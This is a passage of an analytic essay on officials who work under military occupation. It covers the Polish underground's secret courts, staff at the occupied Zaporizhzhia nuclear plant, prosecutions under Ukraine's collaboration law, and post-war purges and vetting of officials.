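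Point 6 was less helpful because it made anyone who served the enemy without "irresistible compulsion" liable to punishment, but did not specify whether a town clerk under a German county chief was serving the enemy. The ministers' decision of 1939 suggested that he was not, but a clerk who had read only the code could reasonably have worried that he was.

The underground also burned or hid municipal files that the Germans used to calculate each farm's compulsory deliveries. Resistance groups did this in most municipalities of Puławy county in May 1943, and elsewhere they tried to spare the peasants' land titles kept in the same buildings. Without the files, the Germans could not collect deliveries properly for several months. They responded by moving twenty of the municipal offices into four towns, so peasants presumably had to travel further for ordinary business.

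By Majewski's figures, peasants in the General Government delivered only about 40 percent of the required grain in 1942. They could also earn more on the black market, so the underground was asking for something already in their interest. A campaign against going to the cinema was a harder test, and attendance at Warsaw's cinemas rose from 116,000 in January 1940 to 501,000 in January 1942.

### Judging people who were not there

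In April 1940 the government in exile ordered the creation of secret courts, one set for the armed resistance and another under the Delegate. Each court had three judges, at least one with legal training. The accused was usually absent and often knew nothing about the case, though an appointed lawyer spoke in their defence. A death sentence could not be appealed, but the responsible delegate had to confirm it.

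Leon Nowodworski, who ran the Delegation's justice department, objected to judges sentencing people to death without hearing them. His resistance was one reason the civilian courts started only in early 1943, and the task of organising them went to Korboński's directorate. His objection was reasonable, because an official who was secretly helping the underground could look like a collaborator to his neighbours. But the courts could not summon a suspected informer without giving him the chance to betray the judges.

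Estimates suggest that the underground courts passed more than 3,000 death sentences in total and that the resistance carried out about 2,500 of them. Military courts passed most of the sentences. The activity of civilian courts varied by area. In February 1944, local leaders reported several dozen executions for Kraków but only one for Łódź.

Judging commissions dealt with lesser offences. They could send a warning letter, publish a reprimand or impose "infamy", which deprived people of public office, the vote and their honours. In one three-month period in 1944 the commissions in the Kraków district considered 83 cases:

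- 28 people received infamy, 13 a reprimand and 10 a warning.
- The commissions passed 30 cases to a special court.
- They acquitted two people.

Of 142 decisions published between February 1943 and July 1944, 40 concerned excessive zeal for the occupier, especially among policemen, tax officials and labour-office staff. Another 36 concerned bribery and extortion. (Some decisions covered several offences.)

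A sentence of infamy would have mattered most after the war, and many villagers found it meaningless, so commissions sometimes added a flogging. Some groups flogged people or shaved women's heads without any decision. Wojciech Winkler, who led civil resistance around Warsaw, closed county commissions because he feared people would use them to settle political or personal scores. In February 1944 the Delegate allowed local leaders to have blackmailers and informers killed without a court sentence. The rival administration had set up courts to prevent lynching, but found their procedure too slow for some of the most dangerous cases.

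### The Blue Police

At the end of October 1939, Germany ordered pre-war Polish policemen back to duty under threat of severe punishment. They served under German command in a force called the Blue Police after its uniforms, which eventually had around 16,000 men. They directed traffic and pursued thieves, which people needed more as banditry spread. They also guarded ghettos, caught people for forced labour, and hunted down Jews in hiding.

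The underground did not treat the whole force as traitors. It recruited policemen as informants who could warn people before a raid. In October 1942 it threatened reprisals against those who took part in labour round-ups. It was also preparing a replacement, the National Security Corps, which had almost 12,000 members by early 1944, many of them pre-war policemen. The corps' first commander, Marian Kozielewski, had run the Warsaw police under the Germans until they arrested him in 1940.

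This treatment of policemen made sense if the main question was their loyalty to Poland. But a policeman could warn a Home Army courier, hand over a Jewish family the same day, and still have done what point 7 of the code required. His useful information also gave the underground a reason to leave him in his post. The people most at risk from him had no such value to the underground and few ways to complain to it.

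### Aid to Jews and the dispute over mayors

On 17 September 1942, the Directorate of Civil Resistance publicly condemned the murder of the Jews and put the number of dead at more than a million. It said that it could not "actively counteract" the killing and warned that responsibility would fall on the perpetrators and their accomplices. By then, the Germans had deported most of the Warsaw ghetto's inhabitants to the Treblinka extermination camp.

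The underground could not have stopped the deportations by force, but it could have named the tasks that Polish officials and policemen must refuse, such as guarding a ghetto, as it did for labour round-ups three weeks later. The September statement named none. The Code of Civic Morality did not mention Jews. It threatened death for refusing shelter to someone the Germans were hunting for serving Poland, but created no equivalent duty to shelter someone hunted for being Jewish.

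The Delegation did more from December 1942, when it set up the Council to Aid Jews, known as Żegota. The council provided money, hiding places and false papers, and was supporting several thousand people by 1944. Korboński's directorate sent London regular reports on the persecution. In March 1943 it warned people who blackmailed Jews or their helpers that it was recording their names, and special courts sentenced some of them to death. The Delegation's own members faced execution, but their help came late and was small relative to Germany's murder of roughly three million Polish Jews.

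Historians now disagree sharply about the Polish officials in the visible administration. In *Polnische Bürgermeister und der Holocaust* (2024), a study of 50 officials in 22 towns, Rossoliński-Liebe argues that Polish mayors shaped local policy with German governors and played an important role in the persecution of Jews, both by carrying out orders and by robbing or harming Jews on their own initiative. His later article, *The Polish Mayor of Warsaw Julian Kulski and the Holocaust* (2026), examines Kulski's conduct during the creation of the ghetto and the dismissal of Jewish employees. Kulski was also in contact with the underground.

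Sitkiewicz, who works at Poland's state Institute of National Remembrance, denies that the mayors were partners of the Germans. He says they had to obey without question and had no influence over German law. An *Open Letter on the Stigmatisation of Polish Victims* protested after German and Austrian institutions hosted presentations of the book in autumn 2025.

Sitkiewicz is right that a Polish mayor had far less freedom than a Dutch secretary-general. The term "German-Polish administration", which he criticises in the book, suggests an equality that did not exist. But subordination is no defence for mayors who acted on their own initiative. The French judges looked for such acts when they assessed Papon's personal fault. Whether a mayor acted on his own initiative has to be judged case by case, and secret work for Poland does not prove that he did not.

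### The arrival of the Soviet army

The underground planned to come into the open when the Germans left, with a police force, courts and local officials ready to take over. It did this in parts of Warsaw during the uprising of August to October 1944, but the Germans crushed the uprising and destroyed much of the city. Elsewhere the Soviet army replaced the Germans, and the Soviet Union supported a rival, communist-led Polish government.

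In March 1945 the Soviet secret police invited the underground's leaders to talks and arrested them. A Moscow court tried sixteen people that June. Jan Stanisław Jankowski, the Delegate since 1943, died in a Soviet prison in 1953. Korboński took over as Delegate until the Soviets arrested him too. He was soon released and went into exile, and censors in Poland banned his name. Korboński's successor, Jerzy Braun, went to prison in 1948.

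Membership of the underground, which had been proof of loyalty to Poland during the German occupation, became grounds for arrest under the Soviets. In July 1945 Britain and the United States, the main allies of the Polish government in London, withdrew recognition from the government that underground officials had served in secret for five years.

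## Staff at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

A Polish clerk could lose files or work slowly, and this mostly hurt the Germans. Nuclear plant operators are much less free to do this, because the fuel needs cooling whoever controls the site. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022 and have held it since. Most of its staff live beside it in the town of Enerhodar, so an accident would threaten their own families first.

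### What has to keep running

The plant has six reactors, and none has produced electricity since 11 September 2022. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. A reactor of this size gives off very roughly 200 megawatts of heat just after shutdown. Gorchakov (2025), writing for the environmental organisation Bellona, estimated that this had fallen to at most 0.8 megawatts per reactor after three years, and that the used fuel stored underwater in each unit brought the unit's total to no more than 2.5 megawatts. At 2.5 megawatts, the heat could still boil away about four tonnes of water an hour.

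Pumps carry heat from the nuclear fuel to outdoor ponds, where sprinklers cool the water. Wells have supplied the ponds since June 2023, when the Kakhovka dam collapsed and the reservoir beside the plant drained. The pumps need electricity. Ten power lines supplied the plant before the war, but by November 2026 it relied on a single line, with diesel generators as a reserve. The plant also needs people who can decide which pumps to run, keep the generators working and repair what breaks.

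If all power failed, an accident would take about three weeks to develop, according to the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS in *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026). The water in the storage pools would slowly evaporate until it no longer covered the fuel, which would overheat and could release radioactive material. Gorchakov gives two to three weeks and adds that molten fuel could damage a reactor vessel, or hydrogen could explode. Greenpeace's estimate, reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Record blackout at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), ranges from two weeks to more than a month, depending on which of the six reactors or six pools fails first. All these estimates assume that nobody restores cooling in the meantime.

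The staff had far less time in March 2022, when some of the reactors were still running. Fuel in a reactor that has just stopped can start to melt within hours if cooling fails, as it did at Fukushima in 2011, so a sudden walkout then would have been reckless. By late 2026 a one-day strike would probably have harmed nobody, but somebody still had to cool the fuel year after year.

### Twenty-eight power failures

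The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear safety, has kept experts at the plant since September 2022. It had recorded nine complete losses of outside power by July 2025. The total had reached 25 by mid-August 2026, including 13 in the previous four months, according to Arms Control Today's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (2026).

One loss of external power, which began in August 2026, lasted 18 days. On 30 August the generators had enough diesel for ten more days. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reported on 8 September that repair crews had restored the supply during a local ceasefire that the IAEA had arranged.

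The plant lost external power for the 28th time on 25 November 2026, when its last line failed, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) describes what followed. Four generators started automatically. Staff later stopped two of them and turned off the site's heating to save diesel. They also stopped the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, leaving only the cooling pumps for the storage pools of units 1 and 6 running. Temperatures rose slowly within normal limits, so operators would have to restart pumps from time to time. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026) reported that power from Ukraine's grid returned on 5 December.

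The generators started automatically, but staff had to work out how much cooling they could safely give up to make the diesel last. This required them to know the plant well, and they did it in freezing weather, close to the fighting. Earlier that month a drone had killed one of the plant's electricians on his way to work. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, blamed Ukraine, while the IAEA named no attacker (Katola, 2026, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*).

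### Contracts, threats and departures

During the first six months of the occupation, Ukrainian staff ran the plant under Russian guard and its electricity still went to Ukraine. On 5 October 2022 President Vladimir Putin decreed that the plant was Russian federal property, and Rosatom set up a company to operate it. Petro Kotin, the head of Ukraine's state nuclear company Energoatom, announced that he was taking over the plant's management and told the staff not to sign anything with the Russians.

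Rosatom employees and officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, held mass "conversations" with the staff to make them sign new contracts, according to Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights organisation that interviewed witnesses. In November 2022 they threatened to take away the work pass of one man who refused, ban him from leaving and send him "to the basement". In *They beat us all night*, the organisation's researcher Denys Sultanhaliiev described an operator who said that his captors had beaten him all night and then told him that his shift began in two hours.

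Truth Hounds found that Russian forces had unlawfully detained at least 226 civilians from Enerhodar, including 78 plant employees. It later identified seven places in the town where Russian forces tortured staff. Energoatom has documented 14 employees in long-term detention, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026). Russian courts have sentenced ten of them to between five and 25 years in prison. At least one other employee died after a beating in a police station. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian organisations, and Russia has not let outsiders investigate freely, but the accounts are detailed and agree on the methods used.

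This pressure also made the plant less safe, because an operator who has been tortured overnight is in no condition to respond to a power failure. Truth Hounds concluded that the Russians had increased the risk of an accident by deliberately targeting certified specialists, whose skills the reactors depended on.

Some employees kept working for almost two years without signing with the Russian operator. On 1 February 2024 the plant barred everyone still employed by Energoatom. According to the IAEA's *Update 209* (2024), the remaining workers were people sent from Russia and former Energoatom employees who had taken Russian citizenship and signed with the Russian operator. Energoatom's *The occupiers blocked access permits for all ZNPP specialists* (2024) puts the number of people who lost access at about 360. Almost 5,200 others had already left for territory under Ukrainian control or the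 EU.

The plant had about 11,500 staff before the war, and the Russian operator employed 4,500 there in February 2024. Later that year, management told the IAEA that the plant had about 5,000 staff and was trying to fill 800 vacancies. Management argued that Rosatom's plants normally need fewer people than Ukrainian ones. A plant that produces no electricity also needs fewer people, so the fall in staff does not by itself show that the fuel was in danger.

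According to Energoatom, only 22 of the 159 specialists licensed to operate the reactors before the war were left by April 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". In cold shutdown, the cooling water stays well below boiling point and operators have fewer systems to control.

In summer 2025 the IAEA's experts saw at least three authorised people in each of the six control rooms. Keeping three people in each room over three eight-hour shifts a day would take 54 people, even with no days off, so 22 people could not have staffed the rooms alone. The plant must also have been using operators authorised under Russian rules. In February 2024 its operators were already training on simulators for units other than their own, and the plant was extending their permits to all six units, according to the IAEA's *Update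 211* (2024).

Grossi's assessment was probably right for a plant that stays in cold shutdown, but the IAEA could not fully check it. Its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) records that security personnel sometimes stopped the agency's experts from talking openly with staff, and that maintenance was less thorough than the agency would normally expect.

### Keeping the fuel safe and producing power

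A clerk who updates an address in a population register cannot know how the police will use it. A reactor operator can more easily tell whether a task helps the occupier or protects the population, because the operator knows whether the reactor is cold and cannot start it by accident while cooling its fuel. But several tasks at the plant do both.

| Task | Effect on safety | Effect on production |
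|---|---|---|
| Running cooling pumps and testing generators | Essential | None directly, though it preserves the plant |
| Repairing power lines and main transformers | Brings in power for cooling | The same equipment could carry power out |
| Keeping a reactor hot to heat Enerhodar | Leaves less time if cooling fails | Gives residents heat but produces no electricity |
| Connecting the plant to Russia's grid | Adds a source of power in a blackout | Needed before a restart for Russia |
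| Preparing a unit for a Russian licence | Inspectors check safety | Gives the operator a permit it wants before restarting |
| Loading fresh fuel and starting a reactor | Increases the danger | Produces power |

The plant kept unit 4 hot in early 2024 to heat the town. An operator who wanted to serve the residents had to weigh their need for heat against the slightly greater danger of a hot reactor. All six units were cold by the summer of 2025, and the plant used a diesel boiler for its own heating.

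The connection to Russia's grid is the hardest case. In June 2025 Russia told the IAEA that it had a plan to connect the plant to its grid in a blackout. Gorchakov warned that Russia could present this as saving the plant from disaster while taking the first step towards a restart, and urged the IAEA not to assist. When IAEA experts asked about the plan, those running the plant said that it was confidential or that they had no information. If the diesel were about to run out and no other power were available, an operator should still make the connection, because a nuclear accident would be much worse than a political gain for Russia. The operator would have good reason to object if the Ukrainian line could be repaired in time.

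Russia has been preparing licences and plans for a restart. Its regulator has licensed units 1, 2 and 6, and the plant expected a licence for unit 3 in March 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3*, 2026). The operator said that a licence does not guarantee that a unit will produce power again. In September 2026, Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said there was an approved plan that the company would carry out as soon as the military risks were gone (RIA Novosti, *"Росатом" запустит ЗАЭС при снятии военных рисков, заявил Лихачев*, 2026). A restart would also require more cooling water. The plant has designed a pumping station for one or possibly two reactors, but expects to build it only after the war.

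An operator who has signed with Rosatom might work in the control room of unit 1, watching temperatures, starting pumps and testing generators. For now, she can protect the population without generating power for the occupier, because the unit isn't producing any. If her managers ordered her to prepare the reactor for generation, their intention would be clear, and she could refuse that task while continuing to cool the fuel.

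Russia still gains something from her work. Likhachev has said the maintenance is meant "to prepare all units for future generation", and her presence supports Russia's claim that it runs the plant responsibly. But Ukraine would also want an undamaged plant if it recovered control. Rosatom runs other reactors of the same general type and could send people from them, so her resignation probably wouldn't end Russian control and could leave the fuel with someone who knew the plant less well.

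An operator who refuses to help restart a reactor may not prevent the restart. Managers could dismiss her, have her arrested or bring in a Russian crew. Operators would have more influence if many of them refused together, but Russia's treatment of staff who would not even sign a contract suggests how dangerous that would be. She can still avoid taking part herself, which is a more modest aim than stopping Rosatom.

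Until February 2024, Energoatom employees could cool the fuel without accepting the Russian operator as their employer. Since then, anyone who wants to do the safety work has had to sign a contract with Rosatom and accept Russian citizenship. An occupier may compel essential utility work, but demanding that workers take its citizenship comes close to the forced oath of allegiance that the Hague Regulations forbid.

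### How Ukraine has treated those who signed

Energoatom dismissed the plant's chief engineer, Yuriy Chernichuk, in November 2022 after he sided with Rosatom, which made him director. Energoatom offered work to specialists who left. By March 2024, 333 of them were working on construction at the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant in western Ukraine, and the company planned to have more than 1,500 there by the end of the year. The collaboration law that Ukraine adopted in March 2022 determines whether ordinary workers who signed also committed a crime.

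Ukraine has good reasons not to treat signing a Rosatom contract as harmless. Rosatom needed experienced staff to run the plant and obtain its licences, and every contract made its claim to be the lawful operator look more normal. Thousands of people gave up their homes instead of signing, and others went to prison. Treating those who signed and those who refused alike after the war would also give people less reason to refuse next time.

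However, many people signed under threat, and some could not leave. Kotin himself complained that the Russians were replacing qualified staff with people from nearby towns who did not understand nuclear equipment, and that the equipment was deteriorating as a result. If he was right, each experienced operator who signed and stayed kept the plant safer than it would otherwise have been. This lesser-evil argument is stronger than the one Belgian officials used, because it depends on the replacement's lack of skill, which is easier to establish than bad intentions.

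Energoatom's instruction not to sign made sense in 2022, when staff could obey it and still go to work. After February 2024, they could obey it only by staying away from the plant. If everyone had stayed away, only crews from Russia would have been left to look after the fuel. Energoatom can fairly answer that Russia created this problem by turning away 360 people who were willing to work, but the fuel still needed cooling.

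The Polish government's 1939 rule, which allowed jobs in German-run offices only if they required no political undertaking, would have been wrong here too. A better instruction would have listed the safety tasks that staff could continue even under a forced contract, and the steps towards a restart that they must refuse. Ukraine could then judge people by what they did at the plant. An operator who signed the contract after a beating and kept the pools cool would deserve little blame, unlike a manager who helped the FSB find colleagues who had refused to sign.

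## Punishment for working under occupation in Ukraine

Article 111-1 of Ukraine's Criminal Code, which made "collaborative activity" a crime, judges most officials by the post they accepted rather than by what they did in it. Parliament adopted it on 3 March 2022, a week after the full-scale Russian invasion began, and it came into force on 15 March. It applies only to Ukrainian citizens, and its main purpose was to deter them from working for the occupier.

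### Eight kinds of collaboration

*Four years of “prevention”* (Deputat, Syniuk and Demura, 2026), a study for the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, counts the judgments under each part of the article. Every part carries a ban of ten to fifteen years on holding certain posts or doing certain work. Courts can also confiscate property under all parts except 1 and 3.

| Part | Conduct | Main penalty | Judgments in 2025 |
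|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Publicly denying the Russian aggression or calling for support of the occupier | The ban | 24 |
| 2 | Voluntarily taking a post without managerial functions in an illegal authority | The ban | 13 |
| 3 | Spreading propaganda in schools or introducing Russian educational standards | Up to three years in prison | 88 |
| 4 | Giving material resources to Russian forces or doing business with the occupier | A fine, or three to five years in prison | 127 |
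| 5 | Voluntarily taking a managerial post in an illegal authority, or helping to run an illegal election or referendum | Five to ten years in prison | 473 |
| 6 | Organising political events or information work with the occupier | Ten to twelve years in prison | 35 |
| 7 | Voluntarily taking a post in an illegal court or law enforcement body, or joining or assisting armed groups | Twelve to fifteen years in prison | 382 |
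| 8 | Acts by people covered by parts 5 to 7 that cause deaths or other serious consequences | Fifteen years or life in prison | 1 |

Parts 2 and 5 matter most to ordinary officials. Which one applies depends on whether the post involves "organisational-administrative or administrative-economic functions", which roughly means managing people or property. A clerk who takes a job in an occupied town hall faces a ban, while the head of a department there faces at least five years in prison.

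This distinction makes sense because managers usually have more influence over what an office does and are harder for an occupier to replace. But hospitals and heating companies also need managers. The article makes no exception for essential services, so it covers a manager who orders coal for the boilers as well as one who orders the seizure of flats.

Courts have also classified similar jobs inconsistently. One court convicted the technical manager of a timber unit at a state forestry enterprise under part 2, so he did not go to prison. Another sentenced a senior forester to six years under part 5, and a third gave the director of a similar enterprise twelve years under part 7, treating the enterprise as a law enforcement body. Deputat and colleagues found no explanation in the judgments for choosing part 5 or part 7.

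### Three thousand judgments

By the end of 2025, Ukraine's public court register contained 3,103 first-instance judgments under article 111-1. Deputat and colleagues analysed the 1,143 from that year, compared them with earlier ones, and also used the prosecutor general's statistics on investigations. Their count leaves out judgments that courts barred from publication.

Only eleven of the 3,103 judgments were acquittals, seven of them in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *All She Did Was Help People* had already found a conviction rate above 99 percent, based on research that ended in September 2024. The organisation tabulated 1,948 verdicts from the same register, studied individual case files and interviewed 34 people, including judges, defence lawyers and residents of formerly occupied towns. It also cites the UN human rights office, which counted 1,007 convictions in 1,010 cases between May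 2022 and December 2023.

Fair trials can also produce a high conviction rate. If accepting a post is the whole offence, prosecutors can often prove it with a staff list and a few witnesses, and many defendants make plea agreements. But most of the accused are not in court to contest the evidence. In 2025, courts tried at least 928 of the 1,143 cases, about four in five, in the defendant's absence. Under part 5, the defendant was present in only 56 of the 473 cases, and courts held 47 of those defendants in custody without bail. Detention under this part averaged one year and five months.

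Not all these people did work that the population needed. The figures include propagandists, police officers and people who joined Russian forces. The only person convicted under part 8 was the occupation's "mayor" of Berdiansk. A court found him responsible for transferring grain, fertiliser, vehicles and fuel worth about 6.4 billion hryvnias from private companies to the Russians, and sentenced him in his absence to life imprisonment.

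Deputat and colleagues identified at least eleven cases in 2025 against staff of fire and rescue services, including drivers and a dispatcher. They also found 25 cases against managers of public utilities and at least three against managers in health care. Together, these 39 cases made up about 3 percent of the year's judgments. In its own analysis of judgments, the UN office counted at least 21 people convicted between June and November 2025 for work that an occupier may lawfully require. These counts are too low for such convictions to be typical, but their existence is enough to matter to an official deciding whether to keep the water running.

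### Coal, electricity and a market guard

Human Rights Watch describes two cases from Lyman, a city in the Donetsk region that Russia occupied for about five months in 2022. One concerned a 53-year-old railway station cleaner who had represented her neighbours in dealings with the authorities before the invasion. The head of her district fled when the Russians arrived, and she took over the role. She dealt with the occupation authorities for residents and helped them get food, coal and humanitarian aid. Her lawyer said she was useful because she had a bicycle and could get around.

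Ukraine's security service detained her in January 2023. That August, a court in Dnipro sentenced her to five years in prison under part 5 because she had held an administrative post. According to Human Rights Watch, the case file contained no sign that she had harmed anyone or meant to. An appeal court upheld the conviction in May 2024. Before her trial ended, a senior Lyman official who, according to media reports, had left the city the day before the occupation began told a journalist that people on trial had broken the law and betrayed their motherland.

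In the other case, an electrician became head of the city's electricity service under the occupation and led repairs to its damaged network. He partly admitted guilt but asked the court to consider that the city needed power before winter, and that he had a newborn child and sick older relatives to support. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, confiscated property and banned him for ten years from managing or maintaining electrical grids. An appeal court found procedural errors, lifted the professional ban and released him on probation, but did not clear him of collaboration.

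A man outside Lyman agreed to guard a local market and pharmacy in exchange for food and other necessities. He told the court that Russian soldiers had threatened him and his family. The judges found no "objective data" showing physical or mental coercion, and in August 2023 they sentenced him to four years in prison under part 4. Four months later, another court convicted the head of an agricultural business who had sold crops in Russia and paid taxes to the occupation authorities. It imposed a fine, confiscation and a ban, but no prison term. Part 4 allowed both sentences, but it is hard to see why the guard deserved the harsher one.

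Human Rights Watch could not verify the guard's account of the threats. A court cannot believe every defendant who claims coercion, since a willing collaborator would make the same claim. But few people threatened by soldiers can produce a document or an independent witness. Between May 2022 and August 2024, Human Rights Watch found only one acquittal based on coercion.

### How the Supreme Court reads the article

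The article punishes only people who took their posts "voluntarily", which could protect officials who had little choice, but Ukraine's Supreme Court has mostly interpreted this protection narrowly. In a January 2025 case, it counted a defendant's failure to leave occupied territory when he could have as evidence against him. Courts also treat a salary as evidence that someone worked willingly, although people under occupation still need money for food. In June 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that voluntarily taking a post in an illegal law enforcement body is enough for a conviction, whatever the person then does there.

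The Supreme Court has also widened the range of workplaces the article covers. In June 2024 it held that work in an enterprise or institution was not work in an "authority". In December 2025 it decided the opposite in a case about a forester, using a definition of "occupation administration" from a different law. A state-owned heating company could now count as an illegal authority, so its managers would be at risk of prosecution under part 5.

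In the same judgment, the Court accepted that the Fourth Geneva Convention lets people in occupied territory work to support themselves. It told judges to consider the nature and purpose of the work, whether the person controlled others or restricted their rights, and whether the work helped consolidate the occupation. These factors are sensible and would probably have helped the Lyman electrician. But judges have little reason to consider them if accepting the post is already enough for a conviction. The Court also did not accept the forester's own argument from the convention.

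One judge on the panel objected that someone who follows an occupier's lawful order to work is not acting voluntarily, even without a direct threat. He warned that such a broad reading makes people choose between "poverty and hunger, or long-term imprisonment".

He also questioned whether people under occupation could have known about the law. Russian troops had already entered some towns when it came into force, and many places had no internet or mobile connection. In a case from Svatove, in the Luhansk region, the courts considered it sufficient that the law had been published in the usual way. They noted that the defendant had used Instagram in late March 2022 and that Ukrainian media were still available by satellite or internet. That reasoning is fair for a defendant who was online, but Deputat and colleagues found that in the vast majority of cases courts do not examine whether the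 defendant could have known. The Dutch government had at least sent its officials instructions before the German invasion, though most of them were filed away.

Two other rulings in 2025 were more favourable to defendants. In January, the Supreme Court sent a case about critical infrastructure back for retrial because the appeal court had not explained why the Geneva Conventions did not apply. In December, it required prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted voluntarily, and to answer any evidence that they did not. If lower courts followed the December ruling strictly, prosecutors could no longer rely on a defendant's salary and failure to leave.

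### The arguments for and against punishment

Russia needs local managers for the same reason Germany needed Dutch ones, so deterring them makes the occupation harder to run. The threat of punishment also gives reluctant officials a common reason to decline posts together. Some people also did serious harm, for example by showing Russian troops which flats their neighbours had abandoned. Human Rights Watch accepts that Ukraine may punish people who endanger its security.

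Another argument for the law is fairness to those who refused to cooperate. Some Ukrainians endured torture without cooperating, and others, including thousands of Zaporizhzhia plant workers, gave up their homes. A legal consultant to two Ukrainian ministries pointed to people who had refused despite death threats. He thought anyone who voluntarily took on managerial duties, such as hiring medical staff or signing a hospital's orders, was definitely a collaborator.

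His example shows why that position is weak, because a hospital cannot treat patients for long unless someone hires doctors and signs for supplies. A Melitopol doctor who became a hospital's medical director received a six-year sentence in absentia in January 2023. A Ukrainian judge told Human Rights Watch that the law "normalizes heroism" and treats everyone who is not a hero as a criminal.

Education is a harder case because schools can serve both the children and the occupier's propaganda. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a ten-year teaching ban on a school director, citing the danger of spreading a worldview hostile to Ukraine. This is a real concern with history lessons, but less so with mathematics. Prosecuting teachers on a large scale is also impractical. One human rights lawyer pointed out that Crimea alone has 30,000 to 40,000 of them.

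Critics also argue that the article conflicts with the law of occupation. Human Rights Watch concludes that a person's own government should not punish the essential work that the Geneva Convention lets an occupier require. As the organisation acknowledges, the convention does not address how a government should treat its citizens after an occupation. The argument is strongest for someone the occupier ordered to repair a power line, and weaker for someone who applied for promotion. Even so, it makes little sense to imprison local officials for keeping hospitals open when the law of occupation depends on them to do so.

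The more practical objection is that the article is vague. After its adoption, ZMINA received thousands of calls from people asking whether it covered what they had done. Officials gave conflicting answers. The parliament's human rights commissioner said Ukraine would not prosecute people for taking Russian passports or benefits, but suggested prosecuting anyone who worked for the occupation authorities. The chair of parliament's law enforcement committee wanted to soften the law because some people had to cooperate for humanitarian reasons.

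### Reform proposals

Members of parliament have introduced numerous bills to change the collaboration law, some to clarify its wording and others to increase the penalties. None had advanced when Human Rights Watch completed its report, and parliament had still not amended article 111-1 by spring 2026. Deputat and colleagues attribute this to a lack of consensus and a reluctance to change the law before the active fighting ends.

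Prosecutors have more room to act. In May 2024 the prosecutor general's office told regional offices to follow international humanitarian law and to distinguish criminal collaboration from necessary dealings with the occupier. New cases fell from 2,420 in 2024 to 1,714 in 2025. But they were already falling before the directive, and the largest proportional drop was in minor offences under parts 1 and 2, so it is unclear how much the directive contributed. Courts still convicted utility managers and firefighters in 2025, though some of those cases had begun before the directive.

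Human Rights Watch wants the law to state explicitly that routine services to civilians are not collaboration. It also proposes that the European Union make reform part of Ukraine's accession process. ZMINA's study recommends that parliament:

- write the exceptions in international humanitarian law into the code;
- define coercion in a way that takes account of the general fear under occupation;
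- consider replacing criminal trials for the least serious acts with lustration, meaning exclusion from public posts, and prepare an amnesty law.

The exception for routine services would most help an official who has to decide now whether to keep working. Amnesty can help people who have already worked under occupation, but an official making that decision cannot rely on an amnesty that parliament has not yet passed.

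### The choice to stay and the return of Ukrainian rule

Suppose the director of a town's heating company flees and the Russians offer the post to the deputy, an engineer who knows the boilers. If she leaves town, she commits no crime. If she stays in a job without managerial functions, she risks a ban under part 2. If she becomes director so that someone can order fuel, she risks five to ten years in prison, even though taking the post may keep her neighbours' homes heated.

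If careful people like her refuse, the post may go to someone who expects Russia to stay and so does not fear a Ukrainian court. Officials in occupied Europe said they stayed in their posts to keep out a worse successor, and the law can produce that successor. If Russia had to send its own manager, the law would still have made the occupation harder for Russia, but some of the hardship would fall on residents in the meantime.

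The law also gives her little reason to change course once she has accepted the post. Resigning after three weeks, or secretly protecting people from the Russians, might reduce her sentence but would not undo the offence. The Polish underground's code, by contrast, made it an offence for officials to miss a chance to help, so their conduct in office still affected whether they were guilty.

For the same reason, she may come to fear the return of Ukrainian rule. Lawyers and residents told Human Rights Watch that the law encourages people to abandon occupied towns and gives those who remain a reason to fear liberation, whatever their sympathies. We can't tell from their opinions how many people left or refused a post because of the law. But Ukrainian courts have convicted hundreds of people in absentia, and those still in occupied territory have a clear reason to fear Ukraine's return, since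 they could go to prison.

People can also face punishment without a conviction. A child psychologist in the Kharkiv region cleaned up a closed kindergarten during the occupation, counselled about ten frightened women, and wrote a newspaper article on helping children cope with war. Ukraine's security services cleared her after the Russians left, but a local official told her she would never work for the education department again, citing the article as the reason. A charity hired her but had to dismiss her because the municipality would not otherwise let it work in the city.

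A resident of another formerly occupied city recalled that the mayor had left quietly with his family before the Russians came, without telling anyone else to evacuate. When he returned, he accused those who had stayed and worked of being collaborators. When people asked how they should have fed their families, he said they should have eaten worms.

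## Removing or keeping officials after the regime falls

When a lawful government returns, most of the people who know how to run its offices have just been working for its enemy. The government has to decide whom to punish, dismiss or keep while still providing services such as food rationing. Governments have used criminal trials, administrative purges, vetting and amnesties to deal with these officials, and the same official can go through all of them.

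In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove that the official committed an offence defined in law, and the court can impose a prison sentence. In an administrative purge, a minister or committee can dismiss, demote or reprimand an official whose conduct was legal but who has lost the public's trust. Montbeyre (2006), in *L'épuration administrative dirigée contre les services de lutte anticommuniste*, explains that the French purge after the Second World War punished officials more for their general attitude than for particular acts. Unlike ordinary discipline, which is for officials who do their jobs badly, the purge often punished officials for doing their jobs too eagerly.

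*Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), a guide from the UN human rights office, defines vetting, which concerns future posts, as "assessing integrity to determine suitability for public employment". An amnesty cancels punishments or rules out prosecutions, but it does not make the original act lawful. A policeman who arrested hostages might lose his rank in a purge, go to prison after a trial, be released early under an amnesty and then fail the vetting for a new police force.

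OHCHR recommends judging people by their own conduct and warns against removing everyone who belonged to a group or party. In a hypothetical ministry of 1,000 officials, 100 joined the regime's party and 20 did serious harm, ten of them party members. Dismissing every member would remove 90 people who did no serious harm and leave in place ten non-members who did.

### The Dutch purge

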